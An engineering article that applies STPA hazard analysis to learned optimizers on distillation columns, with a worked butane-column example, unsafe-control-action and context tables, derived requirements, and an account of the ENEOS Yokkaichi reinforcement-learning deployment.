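# Control structure analysis (STPA) of learned optimizers in process plants

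## The layers of plant control and how STPA draws them

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how a system could cause an accident before one happens. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and it has since been used in aerospace, nuclear power, oil and gas, and chemical production. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, some human and some automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. The analyst then asks which commands could be dangerous and why a controller might give them.

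Process plants such as refineries and chemical works suit STPA's control structure diagrams because layers of control loops already run them. Some plants have now added a learned optimizer, a machine-learned program that chooses target values for the running process. Several other controllers and a few people already help control the temperatures and pressures it affects.

### From valves to prices

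This constructed example uses a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. The lighter product leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. A learned optimizer sets the targets for steam and pressure every five minutes.

Sensors and valves form the lowest layer of equipment. Base-layer control connects them in loops. Each loop compares a measurement with its setpoint, the target value, and moves a valve to close the gap, usually within seconds. These loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant computers that also drive the operators' screens. Most use proportional-integral control, which moves the valve in proportion to both the present gap and the gap accumulated over time, so even a small persistent error keeps moving the valve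 until the error is gone.

Control loops can be stacked. In a cascade, a temperature controller's output is the setpoint of a second loop, which adjusts the steam valve to hold the steam flow at that setpoint. Engineers call whatever a controller can change directly its manipulated variable, so the temperature controller's manipulated variable is the steam flow setpoint. The higher layers mostly steer the plant by changing the setpoints of lower loops.

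Model predictive control (MPC) moves several setpoints together. It is useful on a column because steam and pressure both affect the purity of both products, so that separate loops can work against each other. The program predicts how the process will respond to possible moves and picks the moves with the lowest cost. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes a typical cost as

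$$J_c = \sum_{k=0}^{N} (y_k - y_{s,k})^T Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^T R\,\Delta u_k$$

where $y_k$ is the predicted output at step $k$, $y_{s,k}$ its setpoint and $\Delta u_k$ the change in the manipulated variables. A heavier weight $Q$ gives tighter tracking, and a heavier $R$ gives gentler moves. This layer works in minutes.

Real-time optimization (RTO) operates on a timescale of hours and minimizes a running cost such as $J = p_F F - p_P P + p_Q Q$, where $F$, $P$ and $Q$ are the flows of feed, product and energy and each $p$ is a price. Its model usually describes only steady operation. RTO sends setpoints to the layer below, which never holds them exactly. *ARRTOC* (2023) therefore proposes a more robust form of RTO that looks for setpoints that remain good when the lower layers miss them slightly.

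Many plants lack part of this stack. Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually have no RTO layer, and that MPC is common in refining and petrochemicals but has spread more slowly elsewhere. Where RTO is missing, people often choose the economic setpoints by hand. A learned optimizer may therefore take over work done by a person rather than by another program.

Control layers avoid interfering with each other only if their speeds differ enough. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it. At a ratio of about three or less, the layers begin to interact and oscillate. The lower limit of four comes from the first-order response, which completes a fraction $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ of a setpoint change after time $t$, where $\tau$ is the loop's time constant. After four time constants, that fraction is 98.2%. A loop under an optimizer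 that writes setpoints every five minutes therefore needs a time constant of 75 seconds or less to settle between writes. A steam-flow loop should meet this requirement easily, but an MPC layer that itself works in minutes may not, and each new setpoint would then arrive while the layer is still responding to the last one.

Operators can act on any of these layers, not just the top one. They can enter a setpoint, switch a loop to manual and position its valve, or turn a higher layer off. Their view of the plant is more limited. They once worked close enough to the equipment to hear it and feel it vibrate. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) point out in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that operators now depend on a picture that designers have composed for them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the signal for one valve showed whether the valve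 had power, not whether it was open.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip; on the column, high pressure might trip the steam supply. A bypass deliberately, and usually temporarily, disables a safety function, for instance during maintenance. *Engineering 101*, a primer from the engineering consultancy E2G, calls control systems the first line of defence and warns that a plant whose SIS has gone years without adequate proof tests may be running with weakened protection that nobody recognizes. The DCS can also provide a more modest barrier called a clamp, a fixed upper or lower limit on any setpoint it receives.

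### Where the learned optimizer goes

Machine learning can be used at almost any level of this stack. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes some learned components that supply setpoints in place of RTO and others that supply the control law in place of MPC. Most learned optimizers resemble the first kind, although some set valve positions directly.

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a large language model wrote two product-purity setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes, while an unchanged control layer below moved the flows. In one version, a gate ran a copy of the simulated plant 30 minutes ahead under each proposed pair of setpoints and blocked the proposal if the result broke any of nine constraints. When moving the column to new targets away from its normal operating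 point, the language model had, in the most favourable conditions, roughly a third of the accumulated error of a linear MPC, but it had about ten times the MPC's error when holding the column steady against disturbances. These figures come from one simulated column and mainly one language model, so the ratios may not carry over to other plants. They do suggest that the choice of which decisions to hand over matters as much as the quality of the optimizer.

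In closed loop, the control system applies the optimizer's output automatically. In advisory use, a person sees the output and decides whether to apply it. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that advisory software can cause harm even though a human gives every command, because the advice rests on a model of the process and an error in that model can lead the operator to set a valve wrongly. In closed loop, the operator supervises a controller as well as a process and has to understand how both behave. Leveson and Stephanopoulos attribute a significant number of accidents and near misses in the chemical industry to operators' misunderstanding of what an automatic controller was doing.

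### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA rests on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens because no controller adequately enforced some limit on the plant's behaviour. Older methods look mainly for parts that fail or quantities that deviate. A fault tree traces an accident back through combinations of failures. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, the chemical industry's most common method, a team goes through the plant section by section and considers what would follow if, say, a flow were too low. Leveson and Stephanopoulos illustrate the difference with a batch reactor in England, whose computer was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every output where it was. One day, a signal that a gearbox was low on oil arrived just after catalyst had gone into the reactor and the computer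 had begun to raise the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze its outputs, which left the cooling water at its low initial rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air. Every component, software included, had worked as specified. A HAZOP team would probably have listed low cooling flow as a danger, but might well have missed that a gearbox alarm could cause it. STPA covers broken parts too, but it also covers correct responses in the wrong circumstances, and its developers report that it finds more such scenarios than the older methods do.

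### The four steps

The standard handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), divides the analysis into four steps. The first is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is harm to, or the loss of, anything the people concerned value, such as a life, a vessel, a river's cleanliness or a month's production. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A toxic release is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from the town, because engineers can control the release but not the wind. A hazard should describe the whole system, as "column pressure above the vessel's limit" does. A pressure sensor failure is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in the last step. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "column pressure must stay below the vessel's limit".

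The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with their commands and feedback. Controllers with more authority sit higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. The lines show what information can pass between controllers, regardless of the physical wiring. They do not guarantee that commands will be obeyed. An operator may ignore a manager's instruction, sometimes for good reason, and the analysis has to allow for that.

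The third step takes each command in the diagram and looks for unsafe control actions. These come in four types:

- The controller does not give a command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it going too long.

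Each entry must also state the context. Raising the steam setpoint is usually routine, but it is dangerous when the condenser is short of cooling water. The context must be the actual state of the plant, not the controller's estimate of it, because an incorrect estimate is a cause to look for later.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Rodríguez and Díaz, in *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, found them too coarse for process plants, where a valve is seldom just open or shut, and added "more" and "less". If an outlet valve controls the pressure in a vessel, opening it too little lets gas build up, while opening it too far does not raise the pressure. The disagreement is largely about classification, since the handbook already puts excessive and insufficient commands under the second type. But the size of the command deserves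 special attention for a learned optimizer, because a setpoint always has a value and keeping the old one is also a choice. When Rosenthal's gate blocks a proposal, it falls back on the last target it accepted. This resembles the rule in the English reactor, and it is safe only while the old target still suits the plant's condition.

The finer division creates more combinations to analyze, because Rodríguez and Díaz multiply the possible states of every command by the possible states of every relevant condition. A reactor with one control loop and two feeds gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and a reactor with five loops gives 243 with only three states each. Analysts can rule out many combinations quickly, because a reactor without one of its reactants cannot overheat by reaction, but they still have to do that work.

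In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would fail to take effect. They look for causes in particular parts of the control loop.

The control algorithm is the rule that turns information into commands. It may be wrong from the start or become outdated as a catalyst ages or a heat exchanger fouls. A human controller's algorithm consists of the written procedure, training and habit. A common flaw is to assume that the previous command took effect.

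The process model is a controller's representation of the state and behaviour of the process, whether the controller is a human or a machine. Even a simple control loop has one, since its tuning encodes an assumption about how strongly and quickly the process responds. In a learned optimizer, the algorithm and the process model may be the same set of trained numbers, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is at fault. Rosenthal makes a related complaint that learned control policies can at best be audited after the fact.

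Feedback keeps the process model up to date, but it can be wrong, late, misread or absent from the design. Some feedback is calculated by soft sensors, which estimate quantities, such as product purity, that instruments do not measure directly or often enough. An error in such an estimate affects every decision that uses it.

The analyst looks last at the path from command to process, where a valve may stick, a message may get lost, or another controller may send the same valve a different command. A clamp can also replace the optimizer's setpoint with a lower one without notifying the optimizer. If the optimizer then reads back its own request instead of the setpoint in force, its process model will be wrong even though every instrument is working.

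### The reference control structure

The diagram for a plant with a learned optimizer has to extend beyond the control room. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) draws a chemical plant with managers, engineers, maintenance workers and operators as controllers. The plant manager sends down production targets and resources, and information about plant status and problems comes back up. The table below applies that pattern to the example column and adds RTO and MPC layers so that it can also be used for larger plants. The engineers in the table include those who retrain the model. The physical process sits below all the rows, and base-layer control and the SIS act on it through their valves.

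The last column marks three kinds of possible fault. "Conflict" means that two controllers can command the same variable. "Feedback" means that a command has no matching feedback, or that a controller lacks information it needs. "Owner" means that a decision has no clear owner. A well-designed plant may already have dealt with these faults, so each entry is a place to check.

| Controllers, upper to lower | Commands downward | Feedback upward | Fault to look for |
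|---|---|---|---|
| Plant management to engineers | Goals and budget for the optimizer, approval of model changes | Savings, test results, known errors | Feedback: reports may cover savings and omit near misses |
| Plant management to operators | Production targets, procedures, permission to use the optimizer | Plant status, problems, incidents | Owner: who may switch the optimizer off when that costs production |
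| Vendor to learned optimizer | Software and model updates, remote changes to settings | Logs and performance data, where the plant shares them | Owner: whether vendor or plant decides when an update goes live |
| Engineers to learned optimizer | Retrained model, objective, limits, list of variables it may write | Prediction errors, record of setpoints written | Conflict: the vendor may change the same model |
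| Engineers to base-layer control | Loop tuning, clamps | Loop performance, record of clamps in action | Feedback: nobody may review how often a clamp acts |
| Engineers to SIS | Trip limits and logic | Trip records, proof-test results | Owner: who rechecks trip limits after the optimizer moves the operating point |
| Operators to learned optimizer | On, off, limits; in advisory use, acceptance or refusal | Proposed or written setpoints, mode, condition of its inputs | Feedback: the screen may show "on" without showing what is under its control |
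| Operators to base-layer control | Setpoints, automatic or manual mode, valve positions | Measurements, alarms, loop modes | Conflict: the optimizer may write the same setpoint |
| Operators to SIS | Manual trip, reset, bypass | Trip and bypass status | Owner: who ends a bypass |
| Operators to maintenance workers | Work requests, permission to start | Equipment condition, leaks, work completed | Conflict: a worker may move equipment by hand that a loop also moves |
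| RTO to MPC | Economic setpoints | Current operating point, limits reached | Conflict: the optimizer may write the same targets |
| Learned optimizer to MPC or base-layer control | Setpoints every five minutes | Measurements, soft sensors, loop modes, setpoint in force | Feedback: a clamp may change the setpoint with no return signal |
| MPC to base-layer control | Several setpoints moved together | Measurements, valves at their limits | Conflict: the optimizer may write one of these setpoints directly |
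| SIS and learned optimizer | None | None, unless someone has added a signal for trips and bypasses | Feedback: the optimizer may go on writing setpoints for a process that has tripped |

Some of these pairs are hard to rank. The vendor, for example, has no authority over the plant but can change the behaviour of one of its controllers. Leveson and Thomas count something as a controller only if it makes decisions to reach a goal, so influence alone is not enough. They add that mislabelling a command as feedback usually does little harm, because analysts will examine missing and late feedback anyway when they look for loss scenarios.

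Some variables are shared for good reason. An operator who can override the optimizer in an emergency is a safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas note the advantage of letting several people abort an operation without going through a chain of command. Sharing is dangerous when no rule decides which command takes priority, or when one controller has no way to detect that the other has acted. On the column, two commands could conflict even though each is reasonable given the information behind it. An operator might lower the steam setpoint because the condenser is overloaded, and the optimizer might then raise it again at its next five-minute write.

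Missing feedback tends to show up as an empty cell when someone fills in the third column, but missing ownership is harder to see because every cell in the row can be full. Engineers may retrain the model, the vendor may package it, a manager may approve the budget and an operator may switch it on, while each assumes that someone else has judged whether the new version is safe to run. Leveson and Stephanopoulos list overlapping responsibility among the basic flaws of a control structure and express it as the question "who is really in charge of control?"

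## Unsafe setpoints on an example distillation column

The example column is invented, with round numbers so that readers can check each step by hand. It separates butane from heavier liquid. Part of the condensed butane runs back down the column as reflux, which washes heavier material out of the rising vapour. At the bottom, a steam-supplied heat exchanger called the reboiler boils off most of the butane left in the heavier liquid. The remaining liquid, with the butane still in it, flows to a storage tank.

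The optimizer writes two setpoints every five minutes, one for steam flow and one for pressure. The steam setpoint is normally 10 tonnes per hour (t/h). The DCS clamps it between 8 and 12 t/h and lets it change by at most 0.2 t/h per write. The pressure setpoint is normally 11 bar, and a base-layer loop holds the pressure there by adjusting the flow of cooling water through the condenser. The SIS shuts off the steam if the pressure reaches 14 bar. The operator sets the feed and reflux flows and could also overwrite the optimizer's setpoints, but the analysis excludes that conflict.

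### Losses and hazards

The people who own, run and live near the column would want to prevent four losses:

- L-1: people die or suffer injury
- L-2: equipment suffers damage
- L-3: a release harms the surroundings
- L-4: the plant loses production or makes product it cannot sell

Three hazards could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing the possible losses in brackets after each hazard, so that anyone can trace a later finding back to the relevant loss.

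- H-1: the column's pressure exceeds the vessel's limit [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4]
- H-2: the column floods, which means that rising vapour holds up the liquid that should run down [L-1, L-2, L-4]
- H-3: the bottom product contains more butane than its tank can safely hold [L-1, L-3, L-4]

H-3 arises because the tank stores liquid at atmospheric pressure. Butane boils at about 0 °C, so excess butane would boil off in the tank as flammable vapour.

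The choice of hazards strongly affects how long the rest of the analysis takes. In *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems*, Kim and Lundteigen (2018) analyzed an undersea gas compressor whose operator adjusts setpoints above a control system and a shutdown system. They found 129 unsafe control actions, of which only 18 led to a gas leak. Another 66 led to compressor damage and 36 merely to low efficiency. The hazard list for the column leaves out inefficiency, which keeps its table short enough to print.

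The optimizer has an economic reason to move both setpoints. More steam recovers more butane from the bottom product. Lower pressure saves steam, because a column needs the least reboiler heat at its minimum pressure (Lipták, *Pressure control optimization*). But vapour expands and rises faster at lower pressure, which brings the column closer to flooding. In a case from *Distillation pressure control troubleshooting*, strong condensation held a new column 0.4 bar below its design pressure, which raised concerns that the column could not carry its full design flow. Higher pressure makes the components harder to separate, so the reboiler has to supply more heat, as an engineer told the magazine *Control*.

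### The unsafe control actions

Each row below has the five parts that Leveson and Thomas require: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. A setpoint stays in force until the next write, and the step limit turns any large change in steam into a series of writes. The duration type therefore covers a series that ends too soon or goes on too long. X is a time the analyst cannot fill in without knowing how fast the pressure rises.

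| No. | Controller | Type | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-1 | Optimizer | Not given | Lower steam setpoint | Steam supplies more heat than the condenser can remove | H-1 |
| ST-2 | Optimizer | Not given | Raise steam setpoint | More butane is arriving than the present steam can boil off | H-3 |
| ST-3 | Optimizer | Given | Raise steam setpoint | The new flow would supply more heat than the condenser can remove | H-1 |
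| ST-4 | Optimizer | Given | Raise steam setpoint | Vapour flow is close to flooding the column | H-2 |
| ST-5 | Optimizer | Given | Lower steam setpoint | The bottom product already contains as much butane as its tank can take | H-3 |
| ST-6 | Optimizer | Too late | Lower steam setpoint | Cooling fell short of the heat supplied more than X minutes ago | H-1 |
| ST-7 | Optimizer | Too early | Raise steam setpoint | Cooling has not yet recovered from an interruption | H-1 |
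| ST-8 | Optimizer | Stopped too soon | Lower steam setpoint | Steam still supplies more heat than the condenser can remove | H-1 |
| ST-9 | Optimizer | Continued too long | Raise steam setpoint | Vapour has begun to hold up liquid | H-2 |
| PR-1 | Optimizer | Not given | Raise pressure setpoint | Vapour flow is close to flooding at the present pressure | H-2 |
| PR-2 | Optimizer | Not given | Lower pressure setpoint | The setpoint is above 11 bar and cooling is weakening | H-1 |
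| PR-3 | Optimizer | Given | Raise pressure setpoint | Cooling is weakening | H-1 |
| PR-4 | Optimizer | Given | Lower pressure setpoint | Vapour flow is close to flooding the column | H-2 |
| PR-5 | Optimizer | Given | Raise pressure setpoint | Steam cannot rise to make up for the harder separation | H-3 |
| PR-6 | Optimizer | Wrong order | Lower pressure setpoint before steam setpoint | The present steam flow would flood the column at the lower pressure | H-2 |
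| PR-7 | Optimizer | Too late | Lower pressure setpoint | The setpoint is above 11 bar and cooling began to weaken more than X minutes ago | H-1 |
| PR-8 | Optimizer | Stopped too soon | Lower pressure setpoint | The setpoint is still above 11 bar and cooling is weakening | H-1 |
| PR-9 | Optimizer | Continued too long | Lower pressure setpoint | Vapour has begun to hold up liquid | H-2 |

PR-3 is the most debatable row. Vapour at higher pressure condenses at a higher temperature, which helps the condenser, so an operator may deliberately raise the pressure on a hot day. But this brings the column closer to its pressure limit, which leaves less time to respond if the cooling then fails. The step limit on steam makes PR-6 more likely, because the pressure setpoint can drop in one cycle while the matching cut in steam may take several.

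The SIS trip at 14 bar does not remove any of these rows, because STPA considers the worst case, in which Leveson and Thomas argue that a safeguard may fail or prove insufficient. *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns* (Mukharror, Harun and colleagues, 2021) shows how a safeguard can be insufficient, using simulations of a loss of cooling water on two real columns at a Malaysian refinery. One column reached the pressure at which its steam shuts off in about seven minutes, and the other in three to four. The steam stopped as designed, but the pressure kept rising because each column had two more reboilers that drew heat from another unit. The relief valves opened within another minute or two and were large enough to protect the columns. The example column's only reboiler uses steam, so a trip would do more to limit its pressure.

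### A setpoint inside its clamp

A clamp might seem to rule out ST-3, but simple arithmetic shows that it does not. Condensing steam gives up about 2,000 kJ/kg, so a steam flow of $F$ kilograms per hour supplies

$$Q = \frac{2{,}000\,F}{3{,}600}\ \text{kW}$$

At 10 t/h this comes to 5.6 MW, and at 11.2 t/h to 6.2 MW. Suppose hot weather and fouling (deposits on the condenser's surfaces) limit the condenser to 6.0 MW, which is enough for at most 10.8 t/h of steam. A setpoint of 11.2 t/h is below the 12 t/h clamp, but about 0.2 MW more heat enters the column than leaves it. Some of the vapour then doesn't condense, and the pressure rises.

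The step limit only spreads the increase over several writes. Starting from 10 t/h, the setpoint passes 10.8 t/h on the optimizer's fifth write, 20 minutes after the first, and reaches 11.2 t/h on the sixth.

Tightening the upper clamp would not solve the problem. At 12 t/h the steam supplies 6.7 MW, which a clean condenser may easily remove on a cool day. Lowering the clamp to 10.8 t/h would limit production all year to protect against hot days, and it would still be too high once the condenser's capacity fell to 5.5 MW. The lower clamp is also a problem because it prevents the optimizer from setting the steam below 8 t/h, which supplies 4.4 MW. If the cooling water failed completely, the optimizer could not cut the heat any further because of a limit that probably exists to protect product quality.

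The calculation ignores the heat that the feed brings in and the products carry away, which can cause an error in either direction. A cold feed absorbs some of the steam's heat before it reaches the condenser, whereas a partly vaporised feed adds to the condenser's load. Mukharror and colleagues suggest that vapour in the feed is one reason their second column reached its cut-off sooner.

Treating 6.0 MW as fixed is a less obvious simplification. Heat transfer follows $Q = UA\,\Delta T$, where $U$ describes how easily heat passes through the surface, $A$ is the surface area and $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference across it. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives this equation for reboilers, but it also applies to condensers. As the pressure rises, the vapour condenses at a higher temperature, so $\Delta T$ grows and the condenser removes more heat. If the vapour starts out 40 °C hotter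 than the cooling water, a pressure rise of about 0.4 bar would let the condenser remove the surplus heat. A real column at 11.2 t/h might therefore settle near 11.4 bar without approaching the trip. By then, however, the pressure loop would have fully opened its cooling-water valve and could not counter the next disturbance.

A larger condenser would give more margin. One of the Malaysian columns has a condenser that can remove the full heat of all three reboilers, and when Mukharror and colleagues simulated a loss of reflux on it, the pressure rose by only about 0.4 bar. Fouling would reduce that margin over time, and a large condenser doesn't help if the cooling water is lost.

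### Context tables

An analyst who fills in a table of unsafe control actions from experience may miss some. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) introduced context tables to make the search more systematic. The analyst picks a command, lists the process variables that bear on the hazards, and writes a row for every combination of their values. For each row, the analyst judges whether giving the command would be hazardous, and separately whether withholding it would be.

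Three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations for raising the steam setpoint. Merging rows in which a variable makes little difference leaves six.

| Condenser | Vapour flow | Butane in bottom product | Hazard if steam goes up | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can take the extra heat | Well below flooding | Acceptable | None | None |
| Can take the extra heat | Well below flooding | Too high | None | H-3 |
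| Can take the extra heat | Close to flooding | Acceptable | H-2 | None |
| Can take the extra heat | Close to flooding | Too high | H-2 | H-3 |
| Cannot take it | Either | Acceptable | H-1, and H-2 if close to flooding | None |
| Cannot take it | Either | Too high | H-1, and H-2 if close to flooding | H-3 |

In the fourth and sixth rows, both choices are hazardous. Thomas gives a formal check for such conflicts:

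$$HP(H_1, C, A, Co) \Rightarrow \neg HNP(H_2, C, A, Co)$$

$HP$ means that hazard $H_1$ results if controller $C$ gives command $A$ in context $Co$, and $HNP$ means that hazard $H_2$ results if the controller does not give it. The design passes if no context makes both true. If it fails, the designer can accept the lesser hazard, but Thomas considers it usually better to change the design. On the column, no steam setpoint resolves the conflict. Reducing the feed would, but only the operator can do that. The design therefore needs a signal telling the operator that the optimizer has no safe setpoint left, and a rule about who then cuts the feed. The list of unsafe control actions did not show either need because it covers one command at a time.

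Context tables also help find missing feedback. Thomas notes that a controller cannot avoid a hazardous context unless its process model includes every variable that defines the context. No single instrument on the column measures how much more heat the condenser could remove, so a soft sensor has to estimate it from water flows and temperatures. Another soft sensor might estimate the butane in the bottom product from the column's temperature. Lipták warns that temperature indicates composition only at constant pressure, but the optimizer changes the pressure. Unless the soft sensor corrects for this, each new pressure setpoint will distort the feedback that the optimizer uses to choose the steam setpoint.

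The number of rows in a table is the product of the number of values each variable can take, as with Rodríguez and Díaz's combinations. Thomas's table for closing a steam valve at a nuclear power plant has four variables with two values each, which makes 16 rows. With three values each, it would have 81. In the compressor that Kim and Lundteigen studied, the operator's process model has five measurements that can be low, normal or high, and two sets of equipment that may or may not be leaking gas. A full table would need 3⁵ × 2² = 972 rows for each command. Kim and Lundteigen kept their tables small by including only the variables relevant to each command. The table for the valve that drains liquid, for example, included only the liquid level.

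Thomas offers other ways to save work. Merging rows cut one table for a train's doors from 16 rows to six. An analyst can also write rules for software to apply. For the column, one rule could be that raising the steam is hazardous whenever the condenser cannot take the extra heat, which settles half of the eight combinations. Thomas reports filling tables of several hundred rows with a few such rules. Continuous variables must be split into ranges that leave no gaps. "Open" and "closed", for example, leave out a door that is partly open. Experts still have to write the rules and check the judgements, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive partly for that reason.

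Setpoints are even harder to analyze with STPA, because whether a setpoint is safe depends on its value as well as the state of the plant. With a 6.0 MW condenser, a setpoint of 10.6 t/h is safe but one of 11.0 t/h is not. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) covers controllers that learn by trial and error. It describes analyzing every combination of state and action as computationally intractable when the values are continuous. Instead, it divides the controller's task into phases and tests the trained controller in each phase with disturbances such as noisy sensors and slow actuators. These tests can establish the range of conditions in which the controller has performed safely, but they give no formal guarantee. The paper demonstrates the method on a drone rather than a process plant. On the column, the phases might be steady running and a change of feed, and the disturbances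 might include a loss of condenser capacity.

### Why the optimizer might write 11.2

The fourth step looks for reasons why the steam flow might be 11.2 t/h when the condenser can remove only 6.0 MW. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes, according to where the control loop goes wrong. On the column they might look like this:

- The feedback is correct, but the controller acts unsafely. The optimizer receives a reading that the cooling-water valve is fully open. It raises the steam anyway, because its training data came from months when the condenser was clean and more steam always paid.
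- The feedback does not show the true state. The soft sensor estimates the condenser's capacity from the water flow alone and so misses the fouling.
- The controller gives a safe command that does not get through. The optimizer writes 10.4 t/h, but a broken connection leaves 11.2 in force.
- The command gets through, but the process does not respond as expected. The DCS receives 10.4 t/h and moves the steam valve, which sticks and leaves the flow at 11.2.

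These scenarios need different fixes. A better soft sensor would account for the fouling, but it would not help an optimizer that already had the correct reading and had learned the wrong response. Retraining might correct that response. A limit in the DCS would work whatever the optimizer had learned, if the limit was based on a sound estimate of the condenser's capacity.

Thomas reports that sorting scenarios this way often reveals flaws that nobody had noticed, though it adds steps and takes longer to teach. In one project, engineers who knew the system needed less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for a scenario. These are the developer's own results, but the short time is plausible because the engineers using the template have only one narrow question to answer.

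### Three testable requirements

Inverting an unsafe control action gives a requirement. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* does this for a chemical reactor whose computer might open the cooling-water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve. The requirement is to open the cooling-water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. The reactor's valves are either open or shut, but a requirement for a setpoint also needs a value, which may have to change with the plant.

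For ST-3, the steam setpoint must stay below a limit that moves with the condenser's capacity. Each megawatt corresponds to 1.8 t/h of steam, so with a 5% margin the limit is

$$F_{max} = 0.95 \times 1.8 \times Q_c$$

where $Q_c$ is the estimated capacity in megawatts and $F_{max}$ is in t/h. A capacity of 7.0 MW gives a limit of 12.0 t/h, the same as the old clamp. At 6.0 MW the limit falls to 10.3 t/h, which still allows normal operation. Below about 4.7 MW it drops under the lower clamp of 8 t/h, so the requirement must state that the moving limit takes priority. To test it, engineers can feed the DCS an estimate of 6.0 MW and a write of 11.2 t/h, and check that the setpoint in force does not exceed 10.3. The margin of 5% is a guess. Engineers would have to set it from the actual error of the soft sensor.

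The requirement for ST-6 could be that the DCS brings the steam setpoint below $F_{max}$ within one minute of the heat supplied exceeding the condenser's capacity. The optimizer cannot guarantee this. The faster Malaysian column reached its steam cut-off in three to four minutes, so an optimizer on a five-minute cycle might not write at all in that time, and a single write could cut the steam by at most 0.2 t/h. The DCS therefore has to act between writes and ignore the step limit. Relying on the operator would also be risky. The refinery's revised procedures give operators one minute to isolate the faster column and two to isolate the slower one after the high-pressure alarm, but under an industry guideline that Mukharror and colleagues cite, ten minutes is very likely to be an acceptable response time. The one-minute limit in the requirement is a placeholder for the example column, and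 a simulation like theirs could supply the real figure.

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate each type of unsafe control action into a formula that software can check against a model of the controller. Apart from a clause for the first step, their formula for a late command is

$$G(\neg cv \rightarrow X(cv \rightarrow ca))$$

where $cv$ means that the hazardous context holds, $ca$ that the controller gives the command, $G$ "at every step" and $X$ "at the next step". In other words, the controller must give the command in the first step in which the context holds. The length of a step matters a great deal here. If each step were a five-minute cycle, a controller could satisfy the formula and still let the column trip. Petzold and von Hanxleden also discuss whether a controller that must give a command in some context has to give it continuously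 or only once. On the column, once would not be enough, because a single cut from 11.2 to 11.0 t/h leaves the steam above what the condenser can handle. For this reason the requirement specifies the level that the setpoint must reach.

For PR-4, the optimizer must not lower the pressure setpoint while the pressure drop across the column exceeds 90% of its value at flooding. The pressure drop is a convenient warning because it rises as vapour holds up more liquid. Engineers can run the optimizer on simulated data with the drop at 95%, vary the prices and feed, and check that it never lowers the setpoint, but this tests only the cases they include. If the DCS blocks the change instead, engineers can test a simple rule rather than a trained model. Blocking leaves the pressure where it is, and in PR-1 it is already too low, so PR-1 needs its own requirement.

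## The Yokkaichi butadiene column: operator and AI on the same valves

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned optimizer has controlled part of a distillation column in routine production for more than four years. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The optimizer comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points.

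Before the project, operators set two valves on this column by hand. They had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings can spoil the product, and use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the balance. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its DCS and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC. Sakura's team chose the column because they did not want to replace loops that already worked. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and all the performance figures below come from Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials.

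### From simulator to closed loop

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns measurements into actions) to increase that reward. Dynamic policy programming keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which keeps learning stable when there are few trials. The kernel part applies what the program learned in one situation to similar ones. The factorial part splits up the choice of action so that the program does not have to consider every combination. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have almost ten million. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute,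 calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the model on it, where its mistakes did no harm. They then tested the trained model on a year of past operating data and on live data. Among other things, they checked how it responded to problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If they found an action hard to explain or an energy saving unclear, they went back to training. For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

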